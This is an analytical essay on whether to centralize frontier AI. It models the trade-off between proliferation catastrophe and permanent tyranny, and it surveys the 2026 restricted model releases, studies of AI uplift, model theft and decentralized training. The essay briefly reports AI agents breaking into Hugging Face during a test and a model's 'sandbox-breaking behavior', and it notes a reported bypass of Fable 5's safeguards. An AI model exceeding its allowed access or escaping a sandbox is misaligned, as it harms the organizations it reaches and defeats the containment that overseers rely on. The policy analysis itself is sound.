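# Weighing an AI proliferation catastrophe against permanent tyranny: decision models of centralization

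## The choice and the simplest model of it

Centralization of AI means placing the development of the most capable systems, or access to them, under one project or a few tightly controlled ones. Under the opposite policy, distributed development, many independent developers and users hold highly capable AI. The choice is hard because each policy lowers the chance of one disaster and may raise the chance of another. If thousands of people hold a system that can help design a pathogen or break into a power grid, one of them may use it for mass destruction. Under centralization, the few people who control such a system may use it to seize power permanently.

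A small decision model makes the comparison explicit. Its inputs are the chance of each disaster under each policy and a judgement of how bad each disaster would be. Two people who agree on all the chances and disagree only about which disaster is worse can choose opposite policies without either making a mistake.

### The two dangers

Both disasters are tails, meaning outcomes of low probability and extreme harm. The word comes from the thin ends of a probability distribution.

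A proliferation catastrophe is mass destruction caused by one of many actors who have obtained dangerous AI capabilities. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its account of it with the Tokyo subway attack of March 1995, in which five members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poison on the trains, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world but was far from having the means. The worry is that capable AI would give the next such group the expertise Aum Shinrikyo lacked. The definition excludes wars between states, laboratory accidents, and AI systems that escape human control, all of which could be just as destructive.

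Permanent tyranny is abusive rule by a small group that its subjects and rivals can no longer end. A dictatorship that collapses after thirty years does not meet the definition, however bloody it was. The idea matters now because AI might do the surveillance, policing and administration for which rulers have so far needed the cooperation of many people.

Hendrycks and colleagues call destruction by individuals "bottom-up" misuse and entrenched rule "top-down" misuse. Governments that fear bottom-up misuse might try to restrict AI to a trusted minority, and could overcorrect in a way that ends in a totalitarian regime. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude, without a formal model, that keeping powerful AI in few hands might reduce the risk of terrorism but might also worsen inequality of power. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much centralization changes each risk and on how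 the person judging it weighs the two dangers.

### Forms of centralization

People who argue about centralization often have different institutions in mind. The most complete version is a single state-backed project, in which a government would gather the leading researchers and most of the computing power into one programme and forbid anyone else to train comparable systems. People usually compare this to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but Gibbons (2026) contends in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

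Nationalization would have much the same result, by taking over companies that already exist. Ackerman calls for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even state ownership in the name of safety and security, and that the United States should refuse them this time too. Ackerman objects partly to concentrated private power. State ownership would replace several competing owners with one, but someone who already regards those owners as a small unaccountable group may see little added danger in that.

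Licensing leaves development with private firms but requires them to get official permission before training or releasing the strongest systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something close to this in an essay of 30 November 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organizations they license, and for a block on training or deploying models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. How centralized such a scheme is depends on where the thresholds are set. If only three firms can pass the tests, only those firms will have the technology, and whoever grants permission can veto any of them.

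Restricted access is the mildest of these arrangements. Several developers keep building models, and each limits who may use the dangerous parts. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the usual tools. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, checks who its customers are, and lets them use it only through a controlled cloud service. Governments can add limits on computing hardware, including export controls. None of this works on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer cannot control the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore require developers to show that a system poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm before they publish it openly.

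### The restricted releases of 2026

Restricted access became ordinary practice at the leading American companies during 2026, beginning with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The model could find and exploit software flaws that nobody had yet discovered. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that Anthropic at first gave it only to a fixed set of companies that run critical infrastructure, in an effort called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems while attackers had no access to the model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the same capability lets a security team fix a flaw and lets a criminal exploit it, so the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work and vetted professionals apply for more access.

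The US government soon began helping to decide who got access. In early June, President Trump signed an order that set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was described as voluntary. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards around its riskiest functions. Three days later, according to the Stimson Center, Amazon told White House officials about a way around those safeguards. The White House then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models because it had no other practicable way to comply.

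O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that on 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", and it expected wider availability within weeks.

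Accounts differ on how much control the government went on to claim. In July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest systems, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described this as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private releases. How centralized the arrangement was depends on which account is right. If companies pick their own customers, a few competitors share control and a customer refused by one can try another, but a single office that picks for all of them controls access even though several firms build the models.

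OpenAI followed the same pattern in September with its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI would release the model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported OpenAI's statement that Astra was considerably more capable at cyber tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini also linked the caution to a July incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

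By November both companies were selling access in tiers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying Anthropic model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which refuses high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model. Organizations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a similar system. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with adjusted safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work. The latest of these is GPT-6 Cyber, which went to a small group of Daybreak Red customers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*,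 it had helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown. Defenders can use these findings to fix the flaws, but an attacker who made them first could have used them to break into systems.

These access restrictions have loosened over time. On the day OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers, it opened the previous version to everyone in the same tier and promised to widen access to the new one within weeks. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor. So far, the companies have restricted the newest capabilities temporarily and then widened access, which falls short of a standing monopoly.

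Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Three days later DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models openly, announced that it would draw up criteria for restricting public access to its flagship models (The News International, *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify*, 2026). DeepSeek's decision may matter more than any single American one. The Stimson Center's article cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. If that is right, restrictions at Anthropic or OpenAI will delay public access to similar capabilities by only months unless the leading open-weight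 developers also restrict their models.

The Stimson Center's article also makes the case against these restrictions well. It says a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but objects to restriction as a lasting policy, which it argues would concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while patching and hardening computer systems goes underfunded. It also warns that a government can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies that displease it. The restrictions were motivated mostly by fear of attacks on computer networks, and the objections were about accountability and leverage. Neither concern is on the scale of an AI proliferation catastrophe or permanent tyranny. But the cases show that companies and officials are already trading wider access against tighter control without any agreed way to compare what they gain with what they give up.

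### Probability, loss and the base case

The comparison uses three ideas from decision theory. A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that expresses how strongly someone expects an outcome. Neither an AI proliferation catastrophe nor permanent tyranny has happened, so people have to judge their probabilities from the mechanisms that might cause them, not from past cases. A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is to the agent, the person or institution making the choice. It can include deaths, suffering, lost freedom and lost future generations, weighted however the agent thinks right.

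The expected loss of a policy is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $100, for example, has an expected loss of $10. In the simplest decision model, the agent picks the policy with the lower expected loss.

The following table shows the base case. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

| Outcome | Distributed development | Centralization |
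|---|---|---|
| Proliferation catastrophe | 10% | 4% |
| Permanent tyranny | 2% | 6% |
| Neither | 88% | 90% |

The three outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, so each column adds up to 100%. Both columns refer to the same period. Centralization lowers the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points, because fewer people can misuse the technology, and raises the chance of tyranny by four, because those who still hold it have more power over everyone else.

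Ten per cent is high for a tail probability, but it makes the sums easy to follow and doesn't affect the choice between the policies. Dividing all four disaster probabilities by a hundred would also divide the expected losses by a hundred, so the same policy would still have the lower expected loss.

### The break-even ratio

Write *C* for the loss from a proliferation catastrophe and *T* for the loss from permanent tyranny, and count the loss from "neither" as zero. The expected losses are then:

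- Distributed development: 0.10 × *C* + 0.02 × *T*
- Centralization: 0.04 × *C* + 0.06 × *T*

Centralization is the better policy when its expected loss is the smaller of the two:

0.04 × *C* + 0.06 × *T* < 0.10 × *C* + 0.02 × *T*

Subtracting 0.04 × *C* and 0.02 × *T* from both sides leaves only what the policy changes:

0.04 × *T* < 0.06 × *C*

This is the rule of the decision model. An agent should centralize if the fall in the probability of catastrophe, times the loss from catastrophe, exceeds the rise in the probability of tyranny, times the loss from tyranny. Dividing both sides by *C* and by 0.04 gives:

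*T* ÷ *C* < 0.06 ÷ 0.04 = 1.5

The left-hand side is the severity ratio: how bad the agent judges permanent tyranny to be, divided by how bad the same agent judges a proliferation catastrophe to be. The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, the severity ratio at which the two policies have equal expected loss. In general:

break-even ratio = fall in catastrophe probability ÷ rise in tyranny probability

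In the base case, centralization lowers catastrophe risk by one and a half points for each point it adds to tyranny risk. An agent who thinks tyranny is less than one and a half times as bad as catastrophe should accept this trade-off, and one who thinks it is worse than that should refuse.

The formula uses only the change that centralizing makes to each probability, not the probability's overall level. If new evidence raised the chance of catastrophe by the same number of percentage points under both policies, the case for centralizing would be exactly as strong as before. Evidence that AI-assisted terrorism is likely therefore does little to support centralization unless there is also reason to think centralization would prevent a good part of it. Likewise, a warning that AI makes dictatorship easier does little by itself to support the case against centralization, because the chance of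 dictatorship may be high however many developers there are.

The severity ratio also matters only when centralization reduces one danger and increases the other. If it reduced both, an agent who minimizes expected loss should want it, however bad they think tyranny is, and if it increased both, they should reject it.

### Two agents, one table

Two agents accept every number in the base case but disagree about how bad the disasters are. One judges them equally bad, which is a severity ratio of 1. The other judges permanent tyranny twice as bad as the catastrophe, which is a ratio of 2. If the loss from catastrophe is set at 1, the loss from tyranny equals the severity ratio. The middle row shows the break-even point for comparison.

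| Severity ratio | Expected loss, distributed | Expected loss, centralized | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.12 | 0.04 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.10 | Centralize |
| 1.5 | 0.10 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.13 | 0.04 + 0.06 × 1.5 = 0.13 | Indifferent |
| 2 | 0.10 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.14 | 0.04 + 0.06 × 2 = 0.16 | Do not centralize |

The agent with a ratio of 1 considers both disasters equally bad, so it compares only the total chance of disaster. That chance is 12% under distributed development and 10% under centralization, so this agent centralizes. The agent with a ratio of 2 chooses distributed development, even though centralization offers a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and distributed development only 88%. This choice is rational because centralization raises the chance of the disaster this agent considers worse, which outweighs the two-point gain in safety.

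The two agents in this example agree about both terrorists and governments, though each might easily suspect the other of being naive about one of them. They choose differently because the break-even ratio, 1.5, lies between their severity ratios of 1 and 2. Another study of how easily AI could help build a weapon would not change the choice of the agent with a ratio of 2 unless it also changed the estimate of how much centralization helps. Evidence can still lead them to the same choice if it moves the break-even ratio above 2, where both would centralize, or below 1, where neither would.

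### Outside the simplest model

The table has no entry for the benefits of AI. Open models help scientists reproduce and extend each other's work, and cheap access helps poorer countries. A single project might forgo much of this, or might deliver some benefits sooner by pooling effort. In the example, each agent prefers one policy by a margin of only 0.02, or 2% of the loss from a catastrophe. If the benefits forgone under centralization exceeded that margin, the agent with a ratio of 1 would choose distributed development instead. How easily they could exceed it depends on how the agent weighs an ordinary good, such as faster medical research, against mass death. The table also leaves out other AI dangers. An accident or a loss of control over an AI system falls under "neither", with a loss of zero. This leaves the comparison unaffected only if the expected loss from such events is the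 same under both policies.

The table also omits partial options, though nearly everything that happened in 2026 was partial. Anthropic and OpenAI competed to build stronger models while each restricted the use of its own. Economists have drawn a similar choice, between disorder and dictatorship, as a curve with many institutions along it. A table with two columns cannot show whether some option in the middle is better than both extremes. It also leaves out measures that reduce the damage without changing access, such as the faster patching recommended in the Stimson Center's article. If these measures worked mainly by making distributed development safer, centralization would reduce catastrophe risk by less than six points, and the break-even ratio would fall.

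The decision model also treats the disasters as alternatives, but one could lead to the other. A government might respond to a devastating attack by taking emergency powers that it never gives back, which is the overcorrection that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The table has to treat that whole sequence as one outcome with one loss, although it includes both a catastrophe and a tyranny. Using expected loss is also a substantive assumption, because it weighs each outcome strictly by probability times severity, whereas an agent especially averse to the worst cases would give them extra weight.

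The probabilities themselves are also uncertain. The base case puts the chance of tyranny under centralization at 6%, but a careful person might put it anywhere from 5% to 8%. At 5%, centralization would raise the chance of tyranny by three points and the break-even ratio would be 2, so the agent with a ratio of 2 would be indifferent. At 8%, the rise would be six points and the break-even ratio 1, so the other agent would be indifferent. Errors far smaller than anyone could rule out are enough to change the answer. For a single, final decision, an agent who minimizes expected loss can use the average of the range and ignore the spread. The spread matters when the agent can wait for evidence or can undo one policy more easily than the other. A company that has restricted access to a model can lift the restriction next month, as long as those who benefit from it do not stand in the way, but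 it cannot take back weights it has published.

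## How centralization lowers the chance of a proliferation catastrophe

In the base case, centralization cuts the chance of a proliferation catastrophe from 10% to 4%. These figures are only illustrative, but simple probability theory shows what would have to be true for centralization to help that much.

### Counting the holders

Call anyone who has the dangerous capability, and can use it without asking anyone else, a holder. Suppose there are *N* holders and each has the same chance *q* of causing a catastrophe during the period, whatever the others do. One holder causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − *q*. The chance that none of them does is 1 − *q* multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one does is:

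chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Let *q* be 0.5%. With 21 holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995^21, or 10.0%. With eight holders, it is 3.9%. Both figures are within a tenth of a percentage point of the base case. One can therefore picture centralization in the base case as reducing the number of holders from 21 to eight.

If each holder has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, each extra holder adds a little under half a percentage point to the total risk while that total is small. Each adds less as the total rises, because a probability cannot exceed 1. With a thousand such holders, a catastrophe is 99.3% likely, and excluding half of them lowers that only to 91.8%. When access is wide and each holder is that dangerous, a policy has to exclude nearly everyone to reduce the risk much.

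The formula can also be used to calculate the risk per user from the total risk. If giving a capability to a million people carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, then the average user has about a one in 9.5 million chance of causing it. That figure could well be right, since few people want mass destruction and most of those who do could not cause it even with help.

### Mistakes by people who mean well

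Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derived the same formula for agents who all want to do good. Each agent can take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery, and does so if her own estimate of its value is positive. The estimates contain random errors. If the step is harmful and each of *N* agents has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In their example, a single agent makes this mistake about 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance that at least one does is about 50%. They call this the unilateralist's curse. The step is taken if the most optimistic agent favors it, even if the group's average estimate is sound.

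"The Unilateralist's Curse" uses the hydrogen bomb as a historical case. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Releasing a dangerous open-weight model is similar, because one developer's decision is enough. The curse is therefore a risk that centralization could reduce even if no holder of such a model is malicious. It would matter a great deal in the world of Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis", where some technology puts mass destruction within almost anyone's reach.

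Bostrom and colleagues propose remedies milder than a monopoly. The agents could hold a majority vote and abide by it, or each could demand a wider margin of benefit before acting alone. These remedies depend on the agents' goodwill, so they would not have restrained a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the prevailing view, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some rashness helped. This reply doesn't settle whether AI developers today are too deferential or too rash.

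### When the holders differ

The formula assumes that every holder is equally dangerous, which is false of a group that includes both hospitals and criminal gangs. When the holders' risks differ, the chance of catastrophe is 1 minus the product of each holder's chance of not causing one. The effect of centralization then depends heavily on who loses access. In every row of the next table, 21 holders together produce a 10.0% chance of catastrophe, and the policy removes the same 13 of them.

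| Where the danger lies | Chance for each of the 8 who keep access | Chance for each of the 13 who lose it | Catastrophe risk after centralizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread equally | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Mostly with those who lose access | 0.1% | 0.75% | 0.8% |
| Mostly with those who keep it | 1.2% | 0.07% | 9.2% |

If the rise in tyranny risk stays at four points, the break-even ratio is 2.3 when the people excluded pose most of the danger, so both agents from the base case, with severity ratios of 1 and 2, would centralize. When the people who keep access pose most of the danger, the break-even ratio is 0.2 and neither agent would centralize. Screening applicants for competence and intent could come close to the first case. The White House's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sorted people by citizenship, which is a much poorer guide to how dangerous they are.

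Independence can fail too, because the same unknown fact may make all the holders dangerous or all of them harmless. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI makes mass destruction easy, in which case each holder has a 10% chance of causing it, and that otherwise nobody can. Each holder's overall chance is still 0.5%, but 21 holders now produce a 4.5% chance of catastrophe and eight produce 2.8%, so centralizing removes only 1.6 percentage points. The reduction is small because, if AI does make mass destruction easy, even eight holders are likely to include one who causes a disaster. An agent who thinks the danger depends mainly on one unknown fact should expect less from a moderate cut in the number of holders than the simple formula implies.

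### Weak actors and powerful ones

Holders differ most in their resources. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many actors with few resources or the handful with vast resources pose the greater risk of a deliberate biological attack. In their model, an actor must complete a series of steps to get from intending an attack to carrying it out. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest to near certainty for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so most actors have very little and a few have an enormous amount.

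An actor must pass every step, so the chances multiply, and a modest disadvantage at each step becomes a huge one over the whole chain. In a cruder version with illustrative numbers, one powerful actor has a 90% chance of passing each step, and each of 1,000 weak actors has a 30% chance. If they all try once and there are n steps, the expected number of successes is 0.9ⁿ for the powerful actor and 1,000 × 0.3ⁿ for the weak ones.

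| Steps | Expected successes, one powerful actor | Expected successes, 1,000 weak actors | Powerful actor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.006 | 98% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 69% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 27 | 3% |

The full model in *Who Should We Fear More* shows the same pattern. If an attack occurs, a powerful actor is probably responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

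This matters because centralization excludes weak actors much more reliably than powerful ones. A government that centralizes AI at home can keep a strong model from a cult or a lone extremist, but it can't stop a rival state from training its own models, and it may itself run the central project. If states are the main danger, the result will resemble the bottom row of the earlier table, where excluding 13 of 21 holders lowers the risk by less than one point. The relevant state attacks are those short of war, such as covert attacks or attacks by groups the state sponsors. Centralization helps most if AI removes steps, or makes them so easy that they no longer stop anyone, because the many weak actors then become the main threat.

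Whether AI can do that depends on which steps are hard. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits actors, according to Sandberg and Nelson's model. AI that helps with all the others would then change little. Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is vastly harder than the rest and that neither biotechnology nor AI makes it easier, so only a well-resourced and deliberately malicious programme could cause a biological catastrophe. He recommends that governments put less effort into controlling access for large numbers of people and more into intelligence work to detect the few big programmes. If he is right, centralization adds very little safety from biological attack. But his argument is theoretical because data are lacking, and it gives little guidance about attacks on computer systems.

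*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the opposite conclusion about who is dangerous. It attributes most of the risk to non-state actors, arguing that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and that bioterrorism has been so rare mainly because of technical limits. It considers a state about as unlikely to use such a weapon deliberately as to start a nuclear war. Much of the disagreement is therefore about willingness, which the table above ignores by assuming that everyone tries. If each weak actor were a hundred times as likely to try as the powerful one, the weak actors would be the more likely source even with ten steps. Deciding which actors are more dangerous requires evidence about who wants to cause a catastrophe as well as who has the skill.

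### What access adds

Denying a weak actor access to AI removes only the danger that AI would have added, so it doesn't reduce the danger from someone who could do the same harm with a search engine. The best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks modelling skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The staff who judged the results did not know which group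 each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The participants with language models got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

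The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also beginners, with four hours of training in using the models. A determined group with some expertise might get more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

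By a rough calculation, if access to AI makes an actor 1.4 times as likely to succeed, AI accounts for about 30% of that actor's risk, and excluding all 13 holders in the base case would lower the total risk by about 1.8 points instead of six. At the top of the trial's range, a factor of 2.62, the reduction would be about 3.7 points. Centralization would still raise the risk of tyranny by four points, so even an agent who thinks the two disasters equally bad would narrowly prefer distributed development. Success on a laboratory task is a poor proxy for the chance of a catastrophe, so these figures are not reliable estimates of the real risk, but they show that the case for centralizing requires AI to make dangerous people several times as likely to succeed. Mid-2025 models do not seem to have done that for beginners in a laboratory, though today's models are stronger.

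### How long exclusion lasts

Exclusion also has to work against people who could get a similar model elsewhere, most easily an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate is based on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

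The estimated lag of open models depends on what is measured. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute has put it at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction in full would raise Epoch's general estimate from four months to nearly eight. The analysis also cautions that private testers often use open models through outside hosting services, which may degrade the models and exaggerate the gap. Nathan Lambert's estimate is similar, at six to nine months.

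These lags are short compared with the period over which most people worry about catastrophe. For example, if each holder's 0.5% chance is spread evenly over five years, a restriction that keeps 13 of 21 holders out for the first four months, and has no effect after that, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10.0% to 9.6%. A seven-month delay lowers it to 9.3%. If centralization achieved only this, it would hardly be worth any added risk of tyranny, although a monopoly lasting a few months may not add much risk either.

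A delay is worth more if defenders use it. Flaws that companies repair during a head start like Project Glasswing stay fixed when similar models become public. The calculation above leaves this out by assuming the technology is just as dangerous in the fifth month as in the first. The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly people can build defences, which probably differs a good deal between software and biology.

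The lag has also become harder to project. Months after the trial of novices ended, anyone could download a model about as capable as the best one its participants had used. On Epoch's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which the participants received about two weeks before the trial ended. But the lag could grow from months to years if DeepSeek and its competitors restrict their best models, as DeepSeek has said it may.

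People who wanted an unrestricted model would then have to train one. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, examined whether this could be done without a large data centre. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their computers over the internet and no central body coordinates them. Distributed training, their term for one company training a model across several of its own data centres, does little to spread control. New methods have made decentralized training more practical by reducing how often the computers must exchange data, in many cases by a factor of about 500. The start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had already used such methods to train models of around 10 billion parameters across processors on different continents.

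Those models performed worse than conventionally trained ones of similar size. Kryś and colleagues expected the largest companies to keep their lead, since they can adopt any improvement in the methods and still have far more computing power. So as of 2025, decentralized training did not seriously threaten a monopoly over the strongest systems. It matters more for slightly older capabilities, which become cheaper to reproduce every year. It would also be harder to stop than an ordinary training run, because a network without a coordinator has no single operator a government could order to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues note that decentralized training could become especially important if the usual publishers of open weights stop publishing, which would otherwise make exclusion last.

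### One target instead of several

The remaining way around exclusion is to steal the models. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson note that merging the Western artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects into one would leave fewer security systems to break into, and possibly fewer models to guard. AGI is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The single project would also have more money for security than any of its predecessors, and probably help from government specialists.

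A merged project would also be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to attract more serious attempts at theft, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences were ready. It would not always be easier to guard, either. Some weak points increase with the number of projects, but others, such as staff and buildings, increase with total size, so a single project that grew large enough could have more of them than several separate firms. Separate firms might also become much more secure without merging if the government helped them or set strict standards. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the net effect on theft is unclear.

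They usefully distinguish theft by weaker actors from theft by China. Centralization probably reduces the spread of dangerous technology to weaker actors, because fewer groups can steal a better-protected model. It is less likely to prevent theft by China, which has the resources to overcome strong defences and a stronger motive to do so if the United States puts all its effort into one project. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, too, a policy that works well against weak actors may do little against strong ones.

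Insiders can also leak a model. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* uses the many-actors formula to calculate the chance that at least one member of a conspiracy gives it away, and the same reasoning applies to a secret project. If 5,000 people can access a model and each has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak is about 5% a year and 22% over five years. Centralization reduces the number of organizations that hold the technology, but thousands of individuals may still be able to copy it. Limiting how many employees can access the full model reduces this risk more than merging companies does.

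Any such leak reduces the benefit of centralizing. If there is a one in three chance that the technology escapes to all 13 excluded holders at the start of the period, the expected reduction in catastrophe risk is four points instead of six. The break-even ratio is then 1, so the agent who thinks the two disasters equally bad is indifferent between the policies.

### What would change the six points

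These influences multiply, so the fall in catastrophe risk roughly equals the risk that the excluded actors would pose if they had AI, times the share of that risk that AI adds, times the share of that added risk that exclusion prevents. In the base case, the excluded actors' risk is about six points and both shares are 100%. Suppose that AI triples what these actors can do, so that it accounts for two-thirds of their risk, and that theft and open-weight copies defeat a quarter of the exclusion. The fall is then 6 × 2/3 × 3/4, or three points, and the break-even ratio drops from 1.5 to 0.75. Neither assumption is especially pessimistic about centralization, but together they lead the agent with a severity ratio of 1 to oppose it.

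Centralizing would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than six points if distributed development gave the capability to more holders. With 40 holders at 0.5% each, the chance would be 18.2%, and reducing them to eight would lower it by about 14 points. Better AI could increase the number of holders without adding users. Many people already have access to capable models but could not cause a catastrophe with them, and they would become holders if a new model did the difficult steps for them. This seems to be the strongest reason to think that the benefit of centralizing will grow, and a trial like Hong and colleagues' with current models would be a good way to test it.

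Centralization would not lower the risk if the excluded actors could immediately download an equivalent model, or if they posed no danger in the first place. It would also not help if it made the remaining holders dangerous enough. Eight holders with a 1.3% chance each of causing a catastrophe produce the same 10% risk as 21 with a 0.5% chance each, so centralizing from 21 holders to eight would increase the risk if each remaining holder's chance rose above 1.3%. This might happen if a central project built more powerful systems than any separate firm could afford, and thieves or malicious insiders then got hold of them.

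Wide access could also protect people. Suppose 21 holders included enough defenders to cut each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.19%. The total risk would then be 3.9%, the same as with eight holders at 0.5% each, so centralizing would not lower it. This is most plausible for attacks on computer systems, where a model that can find a flaw can usually help repair it.

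## How centralization raises the chance of permanent tyranny

In the base case, centralization raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 2% to 6%. Permanent tyranny requires a small group to take control, keep it while others can still fight back, and then rule abusively and permanently. Its probability is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. The numbers in this table are invented to match the base-case totals.

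| Step | Distributed development | Centralization |
|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes control | 10% | 20% |
| The seizure survives early resistance | 40% | 50% |
| The rule is abusive and lasting | 50% | 60% |
| All three | 2% | 6% |

Centralization triples the risk here, mostly because it doubles the chance of a seizure of power. If it doubled that chance but didn't affect the later steps, the risk of tyranny would be 4%. That would be a rise of two percentage points, and the break-even ratio would be 3, so both agents from the base case, with severity ratios of 1 and 2, would centralize. The agent with a ratio of 2 would reject centralization only if it believed that centralization also helps a usurper keep power.

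The chain also includes seizures of power that do not end in permanent tyranny: coups that fail, dictatorships that later fall, and lasting rule that is not abusive. Their combined probability is 14% under centralization and 8% under distributed development. The base case counts them all as "neither", with a loss of zero, although some would be very bloody. If they were on average a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, they would add 0.014 to the expected loss of centralization and 0.008 to that of distributed development. The difference is nearly a third of the 0.02 margin by which the agent with a ratio of 1 prefers to centralize.

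### Seizing control

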